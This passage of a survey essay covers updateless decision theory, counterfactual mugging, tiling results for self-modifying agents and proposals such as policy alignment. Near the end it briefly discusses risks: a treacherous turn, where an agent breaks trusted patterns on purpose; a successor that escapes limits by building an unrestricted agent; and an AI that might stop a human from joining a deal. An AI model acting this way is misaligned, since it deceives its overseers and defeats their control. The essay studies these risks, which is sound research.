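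An updateless agent that freezes its prior too early will also keep acting on that prior's mistakes. Soto thinks an agent can never safely decide that it knows enough, because there is always more to learn and some of it may be important. He compares committing early to a risky gambling strategy. A gambler who stakes everything on each round of an even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning increases their expected wealth by 20 percent a round, but has a 99.4 percent chance of being broke after ten rounds. Agents that keep updating may survive longer, like gamblers who stake only part of their money. But Soto notes that they may instead lose most of their resources to others who exploit them.

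Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see updatelessness as a refusal to learn. For him, learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent can calculate the digit of pi and still pay Omega. It needs to stay ignorant only if a perverse agent punishes it specifically for learning something, and he argued that the punisher would lose value by doing so.

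Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he had caricatured them as scared of information for a general audience. But agents with different priors will plan different responses to the same information, so two agents that both follow Yudkowsky's advice may still choose clashing policies. Soto knew of no convincing argument that superintelligent agents would converge on compatible priors, and he doubted that greater intelligence alone would solve the problem. Getting better at Go helps a player beat humans but not a copy of itself. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness.

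Yudkowsky's reply works for observations that the agent's past self planned for. It doesn't cover the estimates that Appel called unplanned, because the past self used them to make the plan and so couldn't leave instructions for them. Soto therefore seems right about agents with limited computing power. How often their policies would clash is much less certain, because it depends on what priors such agents would have.

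A commenter suggested updating on calculations but not on sensory observations, a position similar to the one Demski had come to favour by 2019. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose some money in counterlogical muggings, but the commenter was willing to accept that. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between the two types of information. He also thought other agents might not follow the same rule, since they could gain by being updateless about calculations.

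### Possibilities the agent never considered

An agent's prior may also leave out a possibility the agent has never thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what a committed agent should do when it discovers such a possibility.

In the paper's main example, Alice plays Chicken against a perfect predictor, with the same payoffs for her as before. She sees the predictor's move before choosing her own. If her policy is to drive straight whatever happens, a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve, so she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor drives straight, it will drive straight and she gets −1. But there may be "crazy" predictors that always drive straight. If Alice's prior probability of meeting one is $p$, her expected payoff from always driving straight is $-10p$, compared with −1 from being ready to swerve. She should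 therefore drive straight if $p$ is below 0.1 and be ready to swerve if it is above.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and has committed to driving straight. She then sees the predictor drive straight and realizes it might be crazy. A "closed-mindedly" updateless agent ignores the new idea and crashes. An "open-mindedly" updateless agent asks what probability it should originally have given to crazy predictors, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that is best under this corrected prior. If that probability is 30 percent, an open-minded Alice swerves.

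If the answer is 5 percent, she still drives straight and crashes. An agent that updated would swerve in both cases, because it would know the other driver wasn't going to. The open-minded agent adds the missing possibility to its prior but doesn't update on the observation that brought it to mind.

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If it foresees that driving straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will drive straight, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that returns to its original policy whenever open-mindedness would let others exploit it, but that agent will crash into crazy predictors even if it now thinks it should have expected them. No agent can always avoid exploitation and also follow the best policy according to its corrected prior, so Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version.

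Macé and colleagues don't settle how an agent should choose its corrected prior. One popular rule keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same, but critics point out that a new idea may give the agent a reason to change them. Macé and colleagues also leave to future work the mathematical possibilities that the agent hasn't considered, so their proposal doesn't yet cover logical updatelessness. Soto thinks the proposal helps show which partial commitments are likely to be safe but doesn't remove the underlying trade-off.

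### Learning which prior to use

Demski has applied the idea more widely. His summary *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as letting an agent change its probabilities somewhat without fully updating on the evidence.

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) begins with an endless counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 every week because of the same coin toss, which came up tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent that pays the first time will pay forever, because it never changes its odds for the coin. After ten years, it will have given Omega $52,000. Demski expects people to grow uneasy as the payments continue, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

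Demski also argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and that a broad prior will include some strange worlds. In his example, an agent initially gives a 50 percent chance of ending up in a world ruled by lizards who reward it if its policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse counterfactual muggings even when it is obviously on Earth. Nomega, a predictor who rewards agents that would refuse Omega, causes the same problem. He concludes that UDT solves the usual decision problems only if the agent's prior already fits them, and that an agent would normally have to learn such a prior.

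Demski considers a principle called "Eventual Learning". At time $t$, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to an earlier time $f(t)$, where $f(t)$ grows without limit. If the agent's prior is always a year behind, it will pay Omega for 52 weeks, at a cost of 5,200 dollars, and then stop. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent will keep paying. This agent isn't reflectively stable, because during the first year it would want to bind its later self to go on paying. Demski presents the principle mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't necessarily endorse it. Soto favours a similar arrangement, in which an early chooser directs a more powerful agent but also keeps learning, much more slowly.

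Demski also imagines designers who know exactly what humans value and are building an updateless AI to pursue it. They want the AI to use the human prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. They would presumably want it to find out which candidate is right and use that one, instead of compromising between the two forever. He thinks people are in the same position with their own beliefs, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

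### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a concrete method and illustrates it with a problem about learning values. An AI knows that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and can find out which within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing. The best policy is to find out what humans value and make that, which is worth 95 on average.

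The result changes if humans also care about what happens in the other world, where humans have different values. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". They are hard to rule out, because someone in the real world might run a detailed simulation of the other one, and humans might care about what happens in the simulation. The table gives the average value of each policy.

| Policy | Humans care only about the real world | Humans care about both worlds equally |
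|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |

In the second case, an updateless AI will make nothing but rainbows, even after learning that humans value puppies.

Demski proposes that the AI treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI falls back on what an agent that updates would do, so each hypothesis is guaranteed at least the value it assigns to that fallback. The AI then looks for the policy with the highest product of gains over the fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, the fallback is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making only rainbows is ruled out because it would be worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis. No policy improves on the fallback for one hypothesis without making the other worse off, so the AI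 keeps the fallback. It gives up 5 units of expected value to avoid the risk of making a world humans consider worthless.

One commenter objected that the AI should make only rainbows here. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, the AI might as well make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided the 50/50 split represents what humans actually prefer. But if it represents uncertainty about their true values, he argued, bargaining serves those values better, whatever they turn out to be. He acknowledged that bargaining sometimes means passing up the policy with the highest expected utility.

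The method fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one over the fallback is then a loss for the other, so the product of gains is zero for every policy they would both accept. The AI then has no reason to choose a policy that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which often considers such a broad range of hypotheses that each one has an opposite. He suggests that the AI might need agreement only from a large enough coalition of hypotheses, designed so that it very probably includes the true human values. The AI would still have to list its hypotheses before they could bargain, so the outcome would depend on how much thinking it had done by then.

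## When an agent has no reason to modify its successor

The Monday agent wants a lock on the Friday agent only because it expects the Friday agent to choose differently than it would have. Another line of research is the search for agents that don't need locks. The aim is to prove that, under stated conditions, an agent that can edit its successor will expect to gain nothing by doing so.

A property "tiles" if agents that have it aren't motivated to change it. The name comes from the way a single tile, repeated, covers a floor. Demski and colleagues make the definition precise by treating an agent as a series of moments, one for each decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one with respect to a set of possible modifications if it wouldn't prefer to make any of them. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to every modification that could remove those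 properties.

A property rarely tiles, or persists from an agent to its successors, unless other properties do too. For example, if an agent keeps a rule against lying only because of how it weighs long-term consequences, an argument that the rule will last must also show that this way of weighing consequences will last.

A useful tiling result must also allow for Vingean reflection, in which an agent trusts a successor whose actions it can't predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this a requirement in 2013 and called it the "Vingean principle", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Embedded Agency* notes that classical Bayesian decision theory is poorly suited to studying such trust because it assumes logical omniscience.

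### Trust by proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, says the aim was to avoid a separate chance of catastrophe at each self-modification, rather than to achieve absolute safety. Such chances add up. If each rewrite has an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, an agent that rewrites itself 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, and after 500 rewrites the chance is above 99 percent. A proof that covers all the rewrites would leave only the risk that its assumptions are false.

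LessWrong's entry *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent of this kind trusts its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, and it also caused the trouble in the Troll Bridge problem.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, gives an example. A bot counts as good if it takes a piece of chocolate and accepts only good successors. Suppose a bot accepts any successor that it can prove is good. To show that this bot is good, its theory must prove that every successor the bot can prove good is good. For a bot that refuses chocolate, this means proving "if there is a proof that the refusing bot is good, then it is good". If the theory proves that, then by Löb's theorem it also proves that the refusing bot is good, which is false.

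An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts all of its own proofs has an inconsistent theory. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could build a successor with a weaker theory that it can vouch for, but if every generation does this, the agents' reasoning keeps getting weaker. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless line of agents that avoids this decline. Each agent can justify switching on the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The same paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which turns the problem into an easier one about accepting another agent's proofs. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean making parts of its code off limits.

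An agent that trusts its successors without any reason can be consistent, but it may put off a task forever because a later self can always do it. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox. It also notes that the positive results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that look for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

### Expectations in place of proofs

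An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to modify its successor if it expects better results from leaving the successor alone than from editing it. It doesn't need to prove that the successor will act well. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't use this to prove that any agent tiles.

Demski has since lost interest in the approach based on proofs. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that they avoid the obstacle in ways that look less suspicious. He finds it more sensible to prove that a whole system keeps its safety properties than to have the system prove that every action is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter when agents cooperate with each other.

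Probability raises its own problem of self-reference, because an agent that reasons about its successor may have to hold beliefs about its own beliefs. Probability theory lacked the well-tested tools that logicians had for theories that refer to themselves. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein helped to address this with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query for the output of any program, including programs that query the same device. A program might query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, so the oracle must sometimes answer at random.

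With such an oracle, a Bayesian agent can have consistent beliefs about a world that contains itself and other agents like it. But the oracle also lets the agent predict what its successor will do, so a tiling theorem for these agents would leave out the hard part of the problem, which is trusting a successor the agent can't predict. No real computer seems able to work this way, either.

### A theorem for UDT

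In 2025, Demski and colleagues published tiling theorems, which they call sketches, for both versions of updateless decision theory. They divide an agent's actions into ordinary actions and self-modifying actions, where a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. Each self-modifying action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that rewires its circuits with a soldering iron could instead pretend to rewire them.

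For UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, a very short proof shows that the agent has no reason to modify itself. The proof assumes that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behavior. Every policy that includes self-modification behaves like some policy that doesn't, so the two have the same utility. Demski and his co-authors weren't satisfied with this proof because a single calculation settles every choice, so no version of the agent ever has to trust another.

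UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately and can be unsure what it will do elsewhere, which makes it a better test of trust. The main theorem says that at any observation $o$, and for any self-modifying action $a_m$ available there,

$$E_p[\,u \mid \pi^*(o) = a_m\,] \;\le\; \max_{a}\, E_p[\,u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\,],$$

where $a$ ranges over the ordinary actions. The agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best ordinary thing it could do. It may still be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't say what it does when there is a tie.

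Counterfactual mugging illustrates the proof. On Monday, before Omega tosses the coin, a robot can leave its circuits alone, pretend to rewire them, or actually rewire them so that it will pay if Omega asks on Friday. Rewiring costs 10 dollars in materials, whether real or pretend. The table gives the robot's average payoff for each option, calculated before the toss with the usual stakes.

| Monday's ordinary action | Friday's action on tails: pay | Friday's action on tails: refuse |
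|---|---|---|
| Leave the circuits alone | +4,950 | 0 |
| Pretend to rewire them | +4,940 | −10 |

One of the theorem's five assumptions, "limited self-modification", requires that the rewiring fix the robot's response to exactly one other observation and not force a further self-modification. Rewiring the robot to pay on tails meets both conditions.

The proof begins by assuming "fine-grained fairness", which means that really rewiring is worth the same 4,940 dollars as pretending to rewire and then paying on Friday anyway. The world may reward or punish an agent for what it does, but not for how it came to do it. In the paper's examples, punishing an agent for walking east is fair, since it could walk another way, but punishing it for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because a hostile world could otherwise punish agents that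 tile. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) uses a similar one, under which neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on whether it has modified itself. Fairness rules out Dai's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which Omega cares how quickly the agent decides. It also excludes any benefit from rewriting code to run faster.

If the robot is going to pay on Friday, its best ordinary action on Monday is to leave the circuits alone, which is worth 4,950 dollars. In the next step of the proof, Friday's action can vary too, but the best pair of actions is still to leave the circuits alone and pay, which is worth the same amount.

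So far, the robot has been imagining a definite action on Friday. The proof now replaces this with a description: "on Friday, I will do whatever belongs to the best pair of actions". The robot might accept this description without having worked out that it means paying. "Faith in joint argmax" says that the description is worth at least as much as the best pair itself. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that makes some quantity as large as possible.) If $\bar o$ is Friday's observation and $B$ stands for the description, the assumption is roughly

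$$\max_{a} E_p[\,u \mid \pi^*(o)=a,\ \pi^*(\bar o)=B\,] \;\ge\; \max_{a,\,a'} E_p[\,u \mid \pi^*(o)=a,\ \pi^*(\bar o)=a'\,].$$

"Action coordination" is the further assumption that the robot is certain Friday's action in the best pair is also the one UDT 1.0 would choose when considering Friday alone. In the mugging, both actions are to pay. The assumption fails in the problem with the red and green buttons. Suppose the agent gives an 80 percent chance to its other self pressing red. Pressing red is then worth 4 dollars and pressing green is worth 2, although the best pair is to press green twice. Pressing green and forcing its next press to be green would be worth 10 dollars, so the agent would modify itself if it could.

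The last assumption, "knowledge of the decision procedure", is that the robot is certain it will do whatever UDT 1.0 prescribes on Friday, even if it doesn't know what that is. Telling it "on Friday, I will do what UDT 1.0 prescribes" gives it no new information, so the proof can drop that condition. With nothing assumed about Friday, the best ordinary action on Monday is worth at least 4,950 dollars. Rewiring is worth 4,940, so the robot doesn't rewire itself.

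The proof fails at this step for a robot that updates, because the robot knows that on Friday it will have seen tails and will refuse. Leaving its circuits alone is then worth nothing, so it would willingly pay 10 dollars to rewire them. A causal agent would turn itself into Son of CDT, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as continuing to use the causal links as they stood at the moment of the rewrite.

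The theorem follows the Vingean principle because the robot needs to know only how it will choose on Friday, not what. But its limit on self-modification excludes the case that interested Garrabrant, where the Monday agent chooses an entire program. Demski and colleagues think much larger modifications could be allowed, though not unlimited ones. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change to itself is good, because it never gets to see all the consequences. Demski's follow-up paper later in 2025, *Communication & Trust*, removed the special class of self-modifying actions. Instead, the agent thinks any action might disrupt its later calculations.

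### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

The theorem implicitly assumes logical omniscience, mostly through faith in joint argmax, which requires the Monday agent to know the value of a choice without knowing the choice. Demski and his co-authors compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it nearly violates the Vingean principle.

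Suppose the agent will make a chess move on Friday. On Monday, each move has its own estimated value, and the highest is 10 units, for a particular knight move. The agent hasn't compared all the moves, so it doesn't know that the knight move has the highest estimate. It knows that its highest estimates tend to be too high, so it values "whichever move I rate highest" at only 7. It therefore values a modification that forces the knight move at 10, and leaving the Friday agent free to choose at 7. The Monday agent would give up almost 3 units to force the move that the Friday agent was going to make anyway.

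A logically omniscient agent wouldn't make this mistake. It would know that "whichever move I rate highest" is the knight move, so it would value both at 10. But it would also know exactly what its successor would do, so the theorem would no longer be about trusting a successor without predicting its actions.

The proof also puts expectations inside other expectations, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano and others developed a framework in which this doesn't lead to contradictions, but no computer could run it. Demski and colleagues consider both difficulties problems of logical uncertainty, which they now prefer to call computational uncertainty.

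The proof also uses the same probabilities $p$ on Monday and Friday, whereas Garrabrant's Friday agent has far more computing power and better estimates. If the Friday agent chooses with its new estimates, it will calculate the trillionth digit of pi and refuse to pay, so the Monday agent will want a lock again. If it keeps using Monday's estimates, it also keeps all their errors. And if Monday's estimates were already perfect, the Monday agent would know the digit too, so there would be no bet to make. The theorem shows that an updateless agent can trust itself if thinking never improves its beliefs, which is not the case Garrabrant asked about.

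### Tiling with a logical inductor

Sam Eisenstat had already proved a limited tiling result for an agent that uses a logical inductor. Each turn, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility depends on the infinite sequence of choices. In the long run, it expects no gain, relative to how much is still at stake, from letting another efficient algorithm choose for it over a fixed number of turns.

The agent can make this comparison only with algorithms whose choices it can calculate in advance. The result avoids the Vingean problem almost completely because it doesn't cover algorithms that consult the inductor's future prices or observe the world. The agent must also judge its own later choices correctly even when another algorithm made the last few choices, a situation in which it has little experience.

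Eisenstat's setup also leaves out predictors, since utility depends only on what the agent does, not on what anyone expected it to do. The agent learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the setup can't represent counterlogical mugging properly. The number of turns has to stay fixed because trust over a long stretch depends on trust at every step. One account compares the agent to a swimmer who knows they would reach a distant island if they kept swimming, but stays on shore because they aren't sure they would keep going at every stroke.

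In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues suggest how to extend UDT 1.0 to a logical inductor. Because an inductor's early prices are so unreliable, they want the agent to respond to what it learns unless it has a good reason not to. Suppose Omega has a coin of unknown bias and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin again, asking for 10 dollars on heads and giving 100 dollars on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. These answers match Appel's advice about which facts are safe to learn, and Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results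 of calculations the same way.

"Logical Updatelessness and the Subagent Alignment Problem" first has to define what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. It proposes using the agent's complete set of beliefs, which are the prices a logical inductor assigns to sentences. A policy then assigns an action to every list of prices the inductor might reach. But a sentence that spells out all of tomorrow's prices is much too long for the inductor to have priced today.

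Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" assigns probabilities to these long sentences. If $P_n$ is the agent's set of beliefs on day $n$, $Q$ is a possible list of prices for the next day, and $Q[\phi]$ is the price of sentence $\phi$ on that list, then

$$P_n(\phi \mid \text{tomorrow's prices are } Q) = Q[\phi].$$

Today's price must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the price of "this digit is even" is 50 cents today and will be either 90 or 10 cents tomorrow, the agent must consider the two equally likely. This partly makes up for the lack of a prior, a problem Garrabrant had found, because another day of thinking now has the form of an ordinary Bayesian update.

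The construction formally works even if the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Such an agent considers any change impossible, so its early self can't plan for one. Demski and his co-authors therefore call the proposal incomplete. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that further requirements would make it good enough for a version of UDT 1.0 that tiles. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Another, which Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes a general rule should believe each case of it, however long that case takes to write down. Soto and Demski had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it wasn't very good, and they didn't get a tiling theorem.

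Demski was still gathering ideas for his next theorem in February 2026. In *Coherent Care*, he writes that a main philosophical question for supporters of UDT is what an agent's prior should be, including which mathematical truths it should contain.

### An unreviewed claim to remove omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a self-published working note, claims to prove the 2025 theorem for agents with limited computing power. The note shows no sign of peer review and gives no author or date, though it cites a manuscript from September 2025. Its website belongs to a mathematics PhD student who calls himself Ed and lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among his projects, so the author is probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

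Suppose faith in joint argmax is slightly wrong, so that the agent undervalues its successor's unknown choice by at most $\varepsilon$. The remaining steps of the original proof do not enlarge this error, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most $\varepsilon$. In the chess example, $\varepsilon$ is 3. The note then also allows errors in action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure, and shows that the three errors add up. This seems useful because it means that a small failure of the assumptions creates only a small incentive for self-modification.

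In the note, the agent faces its decision repeatedly so that the errors shrink. The note uses a model of bounded learning that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed in 2023. In this model, each hypothesis recommends an action and predicts its reward, and the agent tests the hypotheses against the rewards it receives. According to the note, the agent's average incentive to modify itself goes to zero if its estimates track its actual rewards and its probabilities are well calibrated.

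This guarantee is much weaker than the original theorem's "never", because an average can go to zero even if large errors never stop. If the agent had one unit of incentive to modify itself on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and none on other rounds, it would have that incentive only 20 times in the first million rounds, for an average of 0.00002. But the incentive would keep returning and would never shrink, and one permanent modification could remove a property that researchers wanted to preserve.

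*Tiling Without Omniscience* also keeps some strong assumptions about the decision problem. Its main version requires "branch independence", meaning that what the agent does after one observation is no evidence about what it does after another. The note shows why with an example in which action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent's other self does, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 whatever the other self does. But if choosing A is a sure sign of the other self's worse action, and choosing B is a sure sign of its better one, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8, so UDT 1.0 chooses B. Branch independence rules out such cases, although Dai developed UDT partly to handle choices linked in this way, such as those of the two numbered copies.

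This version also requires one action to be best whatever the other self does, and it assumes that the agent's best action is an ordinary one. The last assumption is very close to the conclusion, because if no self-modification is better than the best ordinary action, the argument only has to show that the agent's estimates will eventually reflect this.

The note offers two ways to do without branch independence. In one, the agent checks that what it actually does after one observation is the best response to anything it might do after the other. It then has no lasting incentive, on average, to modify itself, but it may be stuck with a policy that isn't the best available. This approach still assumes that the agent's best action is an ordinary one.

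Otherwise, the agent can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It doesn't have to permanently modify itself to do this. By fairness, it can learn what rewiring is worth by pretending to rewire itself and then taking the action that the rewiring would have forced. This method doesn't require a special pattern in the payoffs, but the decision has to repeat forever, so an agent that will face a mugging only once can't use it. Each combination must also keep the same average reward.

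All three versions assume that a self-modification can change only one response and that the agent and its successor share one inductor. The note leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, so that the earlier agent has to judge it using prices the successor no longer relies on.

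## What the problem implies for the design of self-modifying AI

People who build an AI always have to judge a successor whose beliefs differ from their own. The AI may know far more mathematics than they do, or it may have started from different assumptions. If they want it to follow a policy chosen in advance, they first have to decide whose beliefs to base that policy on.

The arguments about this problem assume idealised agents with definite probabilities and utilities. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), Demski asked whether real agents have a prior, or just a series of partly coherent states of belief. Garrabrant was inclined to think that an ideal reasoner should be updateless, but that an agent which naively pretends to be ideal can cause a catastrophe. One sceptic doubts that complete updatelessness would emerge in practice, because selection tends to produce agents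 that are bundles of heuristics. People have local versions of updatelessness, such as the urge to take revenge when it no longer gains them anything. So the proposals below are at best guides to what a design should aim for.

### Human values with the AI's own prior

Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) came out of a conversation with Stuart Armstrong, who was studying how an AI could learn human values. Demski claimed that an AI could know exactly what a person values, try to maximise it, and still not be aligned with that person. Armstrong challenged him to give examples.

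Suppose a robot with evidence $e$ has to choose an action. Let $U_H$ be the human's utility function, and let $s$ range over the ways the world might be. The robot takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{the robot does } a \text{ when it has evidence } e)\; U_H(s).$$

In the usual approach to value learning, $P$ is the robot's own prior. Demski proposes using the human's prior instead, and calls any attempt to approximate this "policy alignment". The human then has the role that the earlier self has in updateless decision theory (UDT).

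In Demski's first example, the AI starts with a million digits of pi in memory, while the human knows at most a hundred. Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on a digit that only the AI knows. If the digit is even, paying is worth 4,950 dollars by the human's prior and minus 100 dollars by the AI's, so the AI refuses and the human wishes it would pay. If Omega approaches the human instead, the AI may try to stop the human from taking part.

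Giving the AI less knowledge can go wrong too. With a very broad prior, it might think some strange world more likely than ours. Beings in that world might offer to serve human values there if the AI serves their values on Earth. An AI that uses its own prior could accept this bargain, even though the people on Earth would reject it.

The third example involves no predictor. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if it goes well and minus 100 if it goes badly. The AI thinks the plan has a 90 percent chance of going well, so it values the plan at 80. Humans give it a 20 percent chance and value it at minus 60. If there is no time to find out who is right, a value-learning AI carries out the plan and a policy-aligned AI doesn't. Demski grants that a value-learning AI might have set up safeguards long before this point, since people want a say in big decisions about their future.

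Policy alignment also avoids a difficult inference, because a policy-aligned AI needs only the product of a person's probabilities and utilities. A value-learning AI has to separate the two before it can discard the person's beliefs and keep their values, and behaviour alone doesn't show how to separate them.

Demski hoped the idea would also help with logical updatelessness, because a human's beliefs might contain about the right amount of mathematics. People understand what a digit of pi is, for example, without knowing the trillionth one.

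### Objections to relying on human beliefs

One commenter thought the AI in the first example behaves well, because an AI that knows the digit should save the human 100 dollars. Demski replied with a decision problem meant for people who don't accept counterfactual mugging. Omega puts 1,000 dollars in a box if it predicts that the AI will take only half the money, and 10 dollars otherwise. The AI's initial database contains a proof of what Omega does, so the AI regards the amount as settled, takes everything, and gets 10 dollars. Taking half may look better under the prior of a human who doesn't know the proof, and an AI that follows that prior gets 500 dollars.

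The same commenter argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers, but has no chance to explain how, should surely buy the ticket whatever its owner believes. Demski replied that this depends on how reliable the owner thinks the AI is. Suppose a ticket costs 2 dollars and the prize is a million. If the owner thinks the AI's claims to know the numbers are right one time in a million, a policy of buying loses a dollar on average by the owner's estimate. At one time in a hundred, it gains 9,998 dollars. In the first case, Demski sees no reason for people to want an AI that acts on beliefs they have good grounds to distrust.

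This is also Demski's answer to the complaint that human beliefs are too poor to guide a powerful AI. A policy can respond to evidence, and someone who trusts an algorithm more than themselves will want the AI to use it. For example, a manager might trust a planning program and want to hear its answers. Another commenter asked what the AI would use the manager's beliefs to evaluate. Based on those beliefs, the manager would rate "tell me the best plan" highly, but might give a low rating to "tell me to take the northern route", because they don't know that this is the best plan. Demski said he would try to write a proof that the AI could give the answer. It would probably help to count the program's result as an observation, as Garrabrant does with hard computations. The manager could then approve of the AI repeating whatever result it gets. Demski also acknowledged that people can easily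 be wrong about which programs to trust.

Wei Dai raised a more fundamental objection. He was so unsure what his own prior should be that he doubted it contained anything an AI should adopt uncritically. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they only express how much a person cares about each world, it might make sense for the AI to learn that person's probabilities. Demski replied that a policy chosen with Dai's prior would take this confusion into account, and that it could respond to new philosophical arguments and even devote a lot of computing power to looking for them.

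But Demski accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted UDT, "which is not entirely". He saw no more reason to preserve a person's current beliefs forever than to preserve a logical inductor's prices on some arbitrary day. The proposal specifies whose prior to use but still leaves open when to fix it. People keep calculating, so if the owner works out Omega's digit on Tuesday, the AI has to use either the owner's beliefs from Monday or those from Tuesday.

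A third commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI would maximise human values using its own beliefs, but ask for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from what a policy-aligned AI would do. This is easier to defend as engineering than either extreme, though it wouldn't help in Demski's third example, where there is no time to ask.

### Limiting what the successor can do

Designers could also restrict the successor, as in the proposal for a limited successor that may only ask an oracle how good each policy would be. Dai objected that such a successor could still build an unrestricted agent, so the limit would have to cover all later agents together. A cap on their combined computing time might be too harsh, because a thousand agents that run for an hour each use a thousand hours. Memory might be easier to limit, because a thousand agents that each need a gigabyte can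 reuse the same gigabyte if they run one after another.

With either limit, the restriction can't just be a line in the successor's own code. The oracle is also a problem, because the proposer acknowledged that answering a question about a policy might involve building another, even more powerful agent. Someone would then have to trust that agent's answers, which is the delegation problem again.

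Another restriction would be to avoid full self-improvement. In a discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's late-2024 post recruiting people for his research, a commenter suggested assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. Demski thought this underestimated the danger of agents arising inside the system. Without knowing what algorithm the system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Proofs about what the system would eventually converge to don't rule this out either, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge.

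In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant mentioned another option: building tools that aren't updateless and don't think of themselves as algorithms with many instances. Such a tool wouldn't bargain on behalf of its copies or honour commitments it never made. But if it can edit its own code and expects to meet predictors, it may have a reason to make itself more updateless, as the causal agent does before Newcomb's problem. So this design also depends on controlling self-modification.

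### Understanding the successor or testing it

When the successor is too complicated to read, treating it as a black box looks attractive because an overseer only has to watch what it does and restrict what it can affect.

An intelligent agent's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do next. In a description of his research for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, Demski points out that such agents can break patterns that had looked reliable, often on purpose, as in the treacherous turn.

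Methods that look inside the successor could in principle detect this, but only if somebody understands what the methods reveal. *Policy Alignment* has the same difficulty. A complete policy is too large for a person to consider, so the AI would have to represent it compactly, for example as a program. Demski conceded that people might still not understand the program, and that it is unclear what a faithful, understandable version would be.

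If a successor will hold power permanently, understanding how it chooses seems more valuable than testing it, because an argument about how it chooses can cover situations that no tester thought of. The design in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* is a partial compromise, since people need to be able to read the short policy but not the inductor it consults.

### Keeping the goal open to correction

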